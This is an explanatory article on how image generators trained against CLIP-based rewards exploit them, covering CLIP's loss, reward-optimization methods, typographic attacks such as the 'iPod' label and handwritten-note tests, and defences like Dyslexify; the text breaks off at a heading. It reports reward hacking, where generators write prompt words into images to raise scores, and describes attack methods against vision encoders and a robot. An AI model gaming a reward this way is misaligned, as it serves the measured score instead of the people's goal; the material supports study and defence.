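# How Image Generators Exploit CLIP-Based Rewards with Written Words and Adversarial Features

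## What is a CLIP score, and how is it used as a reward?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns a text into a list of numbers, and the other turns an image into a list of the same length. The CLIP score measures how close the two lists are, and a higher score means the text fits the image better. The score takes little computation and needs no human rater. Researchers soon began using it as a reward for image generators, the programs that draw a picture from a written description (the prompt). They adjust a picture, or the generator itself, to raise the score.

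A generator can raise its CLIP score without making a better picture, either by writing the words of the prompt into the image or by adding patterns that mean nothing to a person. These shortcuts are easier to understand once you know what CLIP was trained to do and how developers use it to train image generators.

### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. They built the query list starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its image encoder is either a transformer or a convolutional network, an older design.

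CLIP's developers first tried training the network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly. A simpler baseline that predicted a caption's words but not their order learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet (a standard test) three times faster. Replacing prediction with matching made learning another four times faster. In matching, the network receives N images and their N captions and has to find the N true pairs among the N × N possible ones.

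Closeness here means cosine similarity. Each encoder's output is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the vector of the i-th image in a batch and y<sub>j</sub> the vector of the j-th caption, both scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that CLIP's training minimizes:

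$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i, out of all the images. The factor t multiplies the cosines before they are compared. Training adjusts t along with the model's other parameters, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones.

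This loss depends only on how the cosines in a batch compare with each other. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't give a cosine of 0.30 a fixed meaning by itself. Any feature that helps identify the right caption lowers the loss, whether that feature is an object, a style of painting or a printed word.

### From cosine to CLIPScore

The best-known version of the score comes from work on captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions without collecting human-written ones to compare them with. For a caption vector c and an image vector v they defined

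$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" sets negative cosines to zero as a precaution, although none were observed. It also multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to make scores easier to read. Cosines in its data ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, and the factor spreads them over roughly 0 to 1 without changing how captions rank. The factor suits only the CLIP model used in that paper, ViT-B/32. In papers on image generation, "CLIP score" can mean this rescaled value, the cosine itself or the cosine times 100, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable.

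On 17,000 expert ratings of captions for Flickr photographs, CLIPScore agreed with people more closely than every earlier metric tested, including those that use four or five human-written captions as references. It did much worse on news photographs, where it chose the caption people preferred in 65% of cases, compared with 93% for an older word-matching metric. All of these tests hold the image fixed and vary the caption, whereas optimizing a generator holds the prompt fixed and changes the image in whatever way raises the score. Good agreement with people on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence about images made to score well.

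A difference in reward that looks negligible can correspond to near certainty when CLIP is used as a classifier. Suppose CLIP is matching a prompt to one of two images, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25. CLIP's usual scaling by 100 turns these into 30 and 25, a difference of 5. The loss exponentiates that difference, and e<sup>5</sup> is about 148, so the odds are about 148 to 1 that the prompt belongs to the first image. The same gap is 0.05 as a raw reward and 0.125 in CLIPScore (0.75 against 0.625).

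### Four ways to push the score up

Developers can optimize for a score in four main ways, which differ in what they change and what they need from the scorer.

**Gradient ascent on a single image** leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The best-known example is VQGAN-CLIP (also written VQGAN+CLIP), which its developers released in April 2021. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. VQGAN is a network that decodes a compact latent code into a picture. The method starts from a random image, measures how far its CLIP vector is from the prompt's, and computes how each entry of the latent code should change to bring the two closer. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process 400 times. Because the method needs to compute how the score changes with each pixel, the scorer must be differentiable and its weights must be available.

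Gradients from a single image were noisy, so Crowson and colleagues averaged the loss over many randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of it. The results still often contained patches of unwanted texture, which they reduced with a penalty on the size of the latent code. Human raters gave the method's images 4.6 out of 5 for fit to the prompt, against 3.3 for the best competing method at the time.

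**Backpropagation into the generator's weights** uses the same slopes but changes the generator permanently. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps (50 in their experiments). Their method, DRaFT, passes the slope of the reward back through those steps into a small set of added weights. Going back through only the last step was most efficient. After training, the generator draws higher-scoring images for any prompt without further optimization.

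Again, the scorer has to be differentiable, so a neural network stands in for a person's preference, which is not. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, gives the CLIP score as an example of such a stand-in. The scorer's gradients carry a lot of information. With a scorer of visual appeal, Clark and colleagues used gradients to reach high scores more than 200 times faster than an earlier method that didn't use them.

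That earlier method belongs to **policy-gradient reinforcement learning**, where the generator produces images, receives a number for each, and makes the steps that led to high numbers more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat every denoising step as a decision. Their basic estimate of the direction in which to move the weights θ is

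$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right]$$

Here c is the prompt, x<sub>t</sub> is the partly denoised image at step t, and r is the reward of the finished image x<sub>0</sub>. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. Any program that returns a number can serve as the reward, and Black and colleagues even used the size of the compressed image file.

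Most recent work uses a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares images that share a prompt. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how the method subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A gap as small as 0.05 can therefore still matter. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which brought this kind of training to flow-matching models, a close relative of diffusion models, uses groups of 24 images. If 23 images have a cosine of 0.25 and one has 0.30, the standard deviation is only about 0.01, so the higher-scoring image receives a normalized reward of about +4.8 and each of the others about −0.2. Multiplying all the cosines by 2.5 or by 100 first would not change these rewards. The update reinforces whatever raised the higher-scoring image's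 cosine, whether a better drawing or a written word.

Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty's weight is 0.04 for rewards that check object composition or requested text, but only 0.01 for PickScore, a learned preference scorer derived from CLIP. Training is also getting faster. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, changed how the generator adds randomness during training and matched the best scores of earlier samplers in 13% to 53% less time. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, apply PickScore to an estimate of the finished image at every denoising step, so that each step can be rewarded or penalized separately.

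**Picking the best of many samples** has the fewest requirements. The generator draws N images, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees the top one. The scorer only has to rank images, and the generator can be a commercial service whose weights are private. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's DALL-E, showed images that CLIP had ranked first out of 512.

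These routes also differ in which images they can reach. Selection can find only images that the generator already draws occasionally, and reinforcement learning has a milder form of the same limit. Black and colleagues note that their starting model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed because there was no reward to learn from. Training on related prompts allowed the model to learn it. By the same reasoning, if a scorer favours written words, a generator that can already spell can exploit this more easily than one that can't. Gradient ascent on an image doesn't have this limit and can reach pictures that no generator would produce by itself. Some researchers suspect that backpropagation into the weights invites more exploitation than reinforcement learning does because it has direct access to the reward's gradient,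 but this hasn't been measured.

### Plain CLIP, preference scorers and vision-language judges

The term "CLIP-based reward" covers scorers that were trained quite differently, so a result about one may not hold for another. Plain CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings from the original CLIP model or a retrained copy, neither of which was trained on human judgments of generated images.

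Preference scorers such as PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are CLIP models trained further on people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. They keep CLIP's two encoders and its way of comparing vectors, so they may share its weaknesses, but the additional training could have weakened or strengthened any of them, so each scorer has to be tested directly. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which is also popular, applies a linear formula to CLIP's image vector and does not use the prompt.

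Vision-language judges are language models with image input. In an early version, Black and colleagues had the model LLaVA describe each generated image and rewarded the generator when the description resembled the prompt. Newer judges, such as VQAScore, answer a question about the image, and the probability of a particular answer is the score. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), choosing the best of nine images with VQAScore improved results on difficult prompts two to three times as much as choosing with PickScore. VQAScore still relies partly on CLIP, because its underlying model, CLIP-FlanT5, processes the image through a CLIP encoder.

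Recent training methods seldom use plain CLIP similarity as the only reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the rewards they use. DanceGRPO combines CLIP with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPS. AR-GRPO uses both of these, plus a measure of image quality and a vision-language model that judges realism. T2I-R1 combines HPS with an object detector and two vision-language models. PickScore is more common for the image models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. Flow-GRPO optimizes it, and Zou and colleagues optimize both PickScore and HPSv2.1.

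The reward can also influence a generator indirectly. *Flow-OPD* (2026) takes generators that have each specialized in one reward (object composition, legible text or PickScore) and trains a single student to imitate them. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a student that generates an image in only four steps. Its PickScore specialist scored 23.30 on PickScore's own scale, up from 21.79 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the student reached 22.98. Such a student can inherit traits that PickScore rewarded in its teacher, even though PickScore was not used to score the student's images during this training.

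### Reward hacking

Each of these scorers stands in for a goal, usually a picture that fits the prompt and that people like. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve that goal. Hong and colleagues use a somewhat stricter definition, which also requires results on the true goal to get worse. The difference matters for written words, because a generator may draw a good astronaut and also write "astronaut" above it. The extra score then comes from the word rather than from better drawing, though the astronaut is not necessarily worse.

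Researchers usually detect reward hacking by tracking a held-out scorer, a model that was not used in the optimization. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro with HPS as the reward and tracked several other measures. HPS and the aesthetic score rose, but agreement with the prompt, measured by an object detector, fell. PickScore did not improve steadily, even though it was also trained on human preferences. The images became garish and oversaturated. A held-out scorer can still miss a problem if it shares the weakness that the generator exploits, and two scorers built on CLIP may well share one.

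Two kinds of reward hacking matter most for CLIP. In prompt-word writing, a generator renders words from the prompt as visible text that the user did not request. This exploits the same sensitivity to writing as a typographic attack, in which someone changes how a model interprets an image by placing words in it. An adversarial feature is an image pattern that raises a model's score but has no matching meaning for a person.

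## Why does CLIP respond to written words?

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. Two months after CLIP's release, their paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) described units that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

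A neuron in an image network computes a number from the image and "fires" when that number is high. In a mid-sized CLIP image encoder, one neuron fires for photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". Another fires for the colour yellow and for the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in an older image network, Inception v1, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. CLIP's association of written words with the things they name is mostly limited to the Latin alphabet. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to "Merci" and "Danke", but no sign that the model connects words in Chinese or Arabic script with their meanings.

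To see why this affects the score, it helps to write CLIP's output in terms of its neurons. The researchers approximate it as

$$\text{logit}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

Here x<sub>img</sub> lists the activity of the neurons near the end of the image encoder, x<sub>text</sub> is the vector of the text, and W is a fixed matrix. For a given prompt, W x<sub>text</sub> is a list of weights, one for each neuron. A neuron with a large positive weight raises the score when it fires, whether a picture or a word made it fire. OpenAI describes one neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs across a photo of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

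OpenAI called this a typographic attack. In the best-known example, the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident in its answer with the label than without it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives probabilities for two other pictures. With "iPod" written eight times across a photo of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. For a photo of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "chihuahua" at 17.5%. Adding the word "pizza" to the photo lowered "chihuahua" to 1.5% and raised "pizza" to 83.7%.

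They also tested such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photos. Adding the word "trash" made the model classify 95% of them as waste containers, "shark" made it classify 62% as great white sharks, and "meow" made it classify 47% as Siamese cats. Each attack changed about 8% of the pixels. "Meow" is not the name of a cat breed, so the model was responding to what the word suggests as well as to its spelling. The researchers tested one model from 2021 and had searched for words that worked well, so these results show how strong the effect can be, but not how strong it usually is.

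### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Reading the text in an image is often the easiest way to match the image to its caption, for instance when a photo shows a book cover and the caption gives the title. A photo of an apple with a large "iPod" label might well have a caption about iPods, so "iPod" could have been the right answer in CLIP's training.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how common such captions are. They ran optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in images, on LAION-2B. LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, and many later CLIP models were trained on it. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP.

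Of the LAION-2B images, 54.6% contain text. In 664 million images, a third of the collection, at least one word in the picture also appears in the caption. About 15% of all caption words appear in the picture exactly as written, or 30% if near matches are included to allow for OCR mistakes. The paper's introduction says that over 90% of captions repeat a word from the picture, but the paper's counts do not support that figure.

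These numbers are partly due to CLIP itself. LAION-2B includes only pairs that scored at least 0.28 on OpenAI's CLIP, so a model that already responded to text in images helped choose the data. In Conceptual 12M, a collection that was not filtered with CLIP, 37% of images contain text and only 6% of caption words appear in the picture.

Lin and colleagues then erased the text from LAION images by filling those areas in from their surroundings, and scored the images again with the same captions. Images with text had an average cosine similarity of 0.336 to their captions. Erasing only the words that also appeared in the caption lowered it to 0.299. As a control, they erased areas of similar shape in unrelated places, and the average was 0.334. The words therefore accounted for about 0.035. On the scale CLIP uses for classification, a gap of that size between two images gives odds of about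 32 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one.

That average probably overstates how much words contribute in a random web image, because some of these pairs passed LAION's filter only because of their text. The effect also varies a lot. Some images scored higher after the researchers removed the text, for instance when it was a watermark unrelated to the caption.

To find out where CLIP's response to written words comes from, the team trained new CLIP models on different selections of LAION pairs. Among models trained on 12 million pairs each, the one trained only on images without text reached 37.0% accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on a random selection reached 31.4%, and the one trained only on images with text reached 12.9%. This last model was the best at matching plain pictures of words to those words.

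Smaller runs with 3 million pairs show that the harm comes from captions that repeat the text in an image, not from the text alone. When every image contained text but no caption shared a word with it, accuracy was 13.2%, practically the same as with randomly selected pairs (13.1%). When every caption word appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.3%, because the models had learned to spot text and almost nothing about objects.

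The researchers also trained a larger model on 100 million pairs after removing every image in which OCR found text. They tested it on images that show a single word on a blank background. The average cosine similarity between such an image and its word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a model trained on all of LAION-2B. Cosines from different models are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to explain except by weaker reading. The model trained on text-free images was also less accurate on ImageNet (52.6%, against 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP), but it was trained on a quarter as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how removing text affected accuracy.

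Others have reached similar conclusions. *Less is More* (2023) reports that CLIP models were more robust when researchers filtered or blurred text in their training data. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) also attributes CLIP's response to written words to captions that repeat words visible in the image.

A CLIP-style loss doesn't always produce this weakness, though. *CLIPPO* (2022) compares three models trained with such a loss. The test photographs, taken by Materzyńska and colleagues, show objects with wrong labels on sticky notes, and all three models largely ignored the notes. A model trained with this loss can benefit from reading, but how much it relies on reading depends on the data and other details of training.

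### The attention heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words reach CLIP's image vector. They studied five versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, all with transformer image encoders. This type of encoder cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, called the summary token, which becomes the image vector at the end. In every layer, units called attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary token. Each head divides its attention among the patches and the summary token itself, and copies most from the ones it attends to most.

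The team first looked for where in the network information about the text appears. They wrote wrong class names onto ImageNet photos. At every layer, they trained one simple classifier to name the object from the summary token and another to name the written word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifier could name the written word more than 99% of the time.

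Next, they looked for the heads responsible. They took 10,000 photos with little text of their own, added words along the bottom edge, and gave each head h a score:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}(x)}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

A<sub>h,t</sub>(x) is the attention from head h to patch t of image x when the head updates the summary token. For each image, the fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on the text. Most heads showed no preference for text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and all were in the second half of the network, just before the layers where information about the word rose.

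To test whether the heads that attend to text also influence the answer, Hufe and colleagues switched heads off. Starting with the highest-scoring head and working down, they set each head's contribution to the summary token to zero. If this didn't improve accuracy on the photos with wrong labels, they turned the head back on. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photos had dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. In the end, they switched off at most about a tenth of any model's heads.

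In the ViT-L model, this raised accuracy on photos with wrong written labels from 51.9% to 72.2%, while accuracy on the same kind of photos without labels went from 79.8% to 79.5%. Across the five models, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on photos with wrong labels and changed by less than one point on ordinary ImageNet photos. The researchers had chosen the heads using this type of labeled photo, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on other photos. But accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections they hadn't used to choose heads, all of real photographs with written labels.

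A second experiment adjusted the heads gradually. The researchers fixed the share of attention that the summary token pays to itself at a value α between 0 and 1, and divided the rest among the patches in their original proportions. Raising α reduced the information coming from the patches and weakened the written word's influence on the answer, while lowering α strengthened that influence. Both experiments changed only the selected heads and kept the image the same, so the results are evidence of cause, whereas attention scores alone would show only that some heads attend to text.

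Dyslexify is also a defence, and it requires no retraining. On two of three collections of real photographs, it worked better than an earlier method that adds a learned word to the text prompt. It does not remove the weakness completely, since ViT-L still has a seven-point gap. It also protects only the summary token. The patch vectors, which vision-language judges such as LLaVA use, still contain the text.

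Researchers normally test a defence against attacks designed to get around it. Hufe and colleagues did not, because adding a word to an image is a discrete change, so it has no gradient to compute. This leaves a further gap in the evidence for rewards, since a generator trained to raise the defended model's score would be such an attack. It could learn to exploit any sensitivity to text in the remaining attention heads.

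### How general the weakness is

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of real handwriting. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to "taxi". This gave 1,162 photographs with 206 different words. For each photograph, the researchers made a clean copy by covering the writing with the colour of the note, and another copy with the word typed back in. An encoder then had to choose between two texts, the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time.

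Over 99 encoders, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average when the note had a word on it, and by 36 points when the word was typed. The differences between encoders are large. These are some of the results from the full list in the earlier version of the paper, *SCAM* (2025):

| Image encoder | Training data | Correct with blank note | Correct with wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
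| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| SigLIP SO400M/14 (384 pixels) | WebLI | 99.7% | 85.4% |

OpenAI's original models are the most vulnerable. A result below 50% means the encoder chose the written word more often than the object. The average drop of 26 points understates the problem for good encoders, because 13 of the 99 encoders were trained on comparatively little data and lost almost nothing. Without those 13, the average drop is about 30 points. They were also weaker at recognising objects, with 73% to 91% correct on clean photos, and apparently couldn't recognise written words well enough to be misled by them.

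Westerhoff and colleagues found no correlation between an encoder's number of parameters and its accuracy under attack. Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches tend to be more vulnerable, possibly because small patches preserve the shapes of letters better. Larger notes also mislead encoders more.

Training data strongly affects how CLIP responds to written words. The researchers compared ViT-B/16 encoders that differ only in how their developers filtered one large pool of web images. The encoder trained on the unfiltered pool chose the object 88.7% of the time. This fell to 71.2% when the developers kept only pairs that scored highly with OpenAI's CLIP. Filtering by CLIP score thus passes the weakness on to the next model, as the text-heavy pairs in LAION-2B suggest.

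SigLIP is a family of encoders from Google, trained with a loss that scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. It does clearly better than CLIP in the table, but it also learned from different data. To separate the effect of the data from that of the model, Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same captions. SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, but those averages cover only two pairs of models. The larger models differ by 12 points and the smaller ones by one, so this is weak evidence that the architecture or the loss helps.

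SCAM doesn't include SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP that Google released in 2025, so its results for SigLIP may not hold for SigLIP 2. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) describe SigLIP as still vulnerable and call a complete fix inside the encoder an open problem, but they didn't test SigLIP 2 either.

Vision-language judges can do much better than the encoder inside them. The LLaVA models in SCAM all use the same OpenAI encoder, which was right only 33.9% of the time by itself. Accuracy was 58% with a 13-billion-parameter language model on top and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The notes lowered accuracy by only 3 points for GPT-4o (2024) and 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Adding an instruction not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference, and a more robust image encoder made a small LLaVA model slightly worse.

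### From attacker to optimizer

Nearly all of these tests measure attacks on a classifier, where someone adds a wrong word and the model has to choose between texts. A reward involves a different comparison. Let I be an image and I′ the same image with a word added. The attack succeeds if I′ is closer to the written word w than to the object's name o:

$$\cos(I',w)>\cos(I',o)$$

A generator trained on the CLIP score benefits if adding the word brings the image closer to the prompt p:

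$$\cos(I',p)>\cos(I,p)$$

A label on an apple could change CLIP's classification from "apple" to "iPod" by making the image less similar to "apple", without making it much more similar to "iPod". The 26-point drop in SCAM therefore doesn't imply any particular gain in reward.

Lin and colleagues' text-erasing experiment comes closer, because it compares two versions of an image against the same caption. So does one of their results for images of single words. With OpenAI's CLIP, a word on a blank background had an average cosine similarity of 0.317 with that word, while LAION images without any text averaged 0.322 with their captions. A bare word can thus score about as well as a typical photograph, at least when the text to match is that one word. Most prompts are longer, and one written word covers only part of them.

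A generator's written word also differs from an attacker's because it agrees with the picture. It comes from the prompt, so it is the correct label, and the word and the drawing can both raise the score. An attacker's word is false and has to outweigh the object. The blog post *Pixels still beat text* tested correct labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. CLIP classified 87.37% of the unaltered test photos correctly, and all of them once the handwritten name of the right class was pasted onto each one. This still measures classification, but it shows that CLIP uses a true label as readily as a false one. Words that suit the picture may even work better. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), choosing attack words by their similarity to the image raised the success rate against CLIP by 21%.

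If an image shows a clock next to the word "taxi", a judge can detect the contradiction and discount the word. But if the prompt is for a clock and the image contains a poor drawing of one under the word "clock", there is no contradiction to detect. Good results on SCAM, including GPT-4o's, therefore don't show that a judge would give no credit for the label.

A robot experiment by Iranmanesh and Liu resembles the use of CLIP as a reward, because the text stays fixed and the score has to pass a threshold. In a simulated home, a robot had to find a named object, such as a cup, and carry it somewhere. The researchers placed stickers with the object's name in the rooms. When the cosine similarity between the name and part of the camera image was high enough, CLIP's label replaced the one from the robot's ordinary object detector. The stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 runs, and in some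 of them it picked up and delivered the wrong object. This percentage isn't a general failure rate, because the researchers selected the 59 runs from 1,199 so they could attribute failures to the stickers.

Selecting images by CLIP score can favour written text even without an attacker who intends to add it. The makers of LAION-2B kept the image-caption pairs that scored well, much as a user might keep the best of many generated samples, and Lin and colleagues found that text dominates the top 5% of those pairs. Pairs whose cosine similarity fell by 0.3 or more when the text was erased had originally averaged 0.376, compared with 0.319 for pairs whose similarity rose. People had already put the words into these web images, but a generator has to produce them itself.

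## Do generators optimized for CLIP write the prompt into the picture?

Some do. Within months of CLIP's release, researchers described drawings that contained words from the prompt, and a 2022 experiment traced the letters to CLIP rather than to the generator. Later, language models that draw by writing code learned to print the entire prompt onto the picture. Most of these reports give no figure for how often this happens.

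### Letters in early CLIP-guided art

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) presented a program that draws with coloured curves, using 256 in the main comparison. The program starts with random curves and adjusts their position, thickness and colour by gradient ascent on the CLIP score, as VQGAN-CLIP does with its latent code.

The drawings often contained words. For "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appeared in the top right corner. For "Third Eye", pieces of both words were scattered over the image. For "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", the program drew a smiling face followed by something like "CLIPDRAW". CLIP is the only trained network in this program, so the letters can't have come from a generator that had learned to write words.

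The program scores several randomly tilted and cropped copies of each drawing to filter out patterns that work only from one exact view. This does little against writing, because a slightly tilted word is still readable.

Frans and colleagues also tried to suppress the words. Their drawing for "Hashtag" contained the word many times. They reran the program from the same random strokes but added a penalty for similarity to the phrase "Words and text", weighted at 0.3 against 1 for the prompt. The new drawing had fewer words and showed a set of faces like those on social media. But many such penalties had no visible effect on other drawings. The researchers picked all these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it was.

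The paper on VQGAN-CLIP doesn't mention prompts being written into images, although Crowson and colleagues had watched people use their method for almost a year. One reason may be their prompts, most of which describe a scene and a style, such as "A colored pencil drawing of a waterfall". Another may be that VQGAN-CLIP, unlike CLIPDraw, flips some copies of the image horizontally before scoring them. CLIP probably reads mirrored words less well, so writing would raise the score less.

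### What CLIP can read

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau studied the effect systematically in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022), after noticing that VQGAN+CLIP, given a single word such as "peas" or "police", drew both what the word named and letters from the word.

They first tested whether CLIP's image encoder connects a picture of a word with a photograph of what the word means. They printed each class name on a white background, passed these word pictures and ordinary photographs through the image encoder, and checked which word picture was closest to each photograph. They didn't use the text encoder. The closest word was correct for 15.58% of photographs in Places 365, which covers 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.58% in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.27% and 0.1% of the time. CLIP's usual method, which compares a photograph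 with the class names as text, got 37.25% and 56.72%. The image encoder therefore connects written words with the things they name, but much more weakly than CLIP connects photographs with text.

Next, the researchers tested whether CLIP can recognize written strings that aren't real words. They made pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. Given one of these pictures, CLIP had to find the matching text among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76% of the real words and 62% of the nonsense strings, which were almost certainly not in its training data. A generator could therefore raise its CLIP reward by writing out nearly any short prompt in Latin letters, including an unfamiliar name.

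### Separating spelling from seeing

If CLIP reads letters separately from recognising objects, it should be possible to remove one ability and keep the other. Materzyńska and colleagues tried this with a matrix W that projects CLIP's vector of 512 numbers to a shorter one. Training determines what information the projection discards.

Each training example had five parts:

- a photograph from ImageNet, x<sub>i</sub>
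- the name of its class as text, y<sub>i</sub>
- a picture of an unrelated word, x<sub>t</sub>
- that word as text, y<sub>t</sub>
- the photograph with the word written on it, x<sub>it</sub>

Half of the words were nonsense strings. Let L(a, b) be CLIP's usual matching loss after both vectors have passed through W. It is low when a and b are easy to match. The losses fall into two groups, one for seeing and one for spelling:

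$$V=L(x_i,y_i)+L(x_{it},y_i)+L(x_{it},x_i)$$

$$S=L(x_t,y_t)+L(x_{it},y_t)+L(x_{it},x_t)$$

V is low when the projected vectors identify the object whether or not a word is written over it. S is low when they identify the word whether or not there is a photograph behind it. The researchers trained two projections with opposite aims:

$$L_{\text{spell}}=S-V+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{T}\rVert \qquad L_{\text{forget}}=V-S+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{T}\rVert$$

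The "learn to spell" projection keeps information about letters and discards information about objects, and "forget to spell" does the reverse. The last term, with γ = 0.5, pushes W towards being orthogonal, so that it drops some directions of CLIP's vector without rescaling the rest.

Using all six matching losses did not give the best results. The final "learn to spell" version keeps the three spelling losses and subtracts one of the seeing losses, and the final "forget to spell" version keeps the three seeing losses and subtracts one of the spelling losses. Reading worked best with only 64 dimensions, while "forget to spell" uses 256. On examples held out from training, the results were:

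| Task | Plain CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph → class name | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Photograph with unrelated word → class name | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Picture of a real word → the word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Picture of a nonsense string → the string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

"Forget to spell" removes almost all of CLIP's ability to read words in images. The paper calls the separation clean, which is a slight overstatement. Accuracy on ordinary photographs drops by six points, and writing a word on the photograph still lowers it by another ten, compared with 24 for plain CLIP.

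The projection also works on real labels, although its training used only computer-rendered words. The researchers photographed 20 kinds of object with misleading labels attached, using eight different words on the labels, for a total of 180 photographs. Plain CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and the "forget to spell" version in 77.2%.

### Changing the scorer changes the letters

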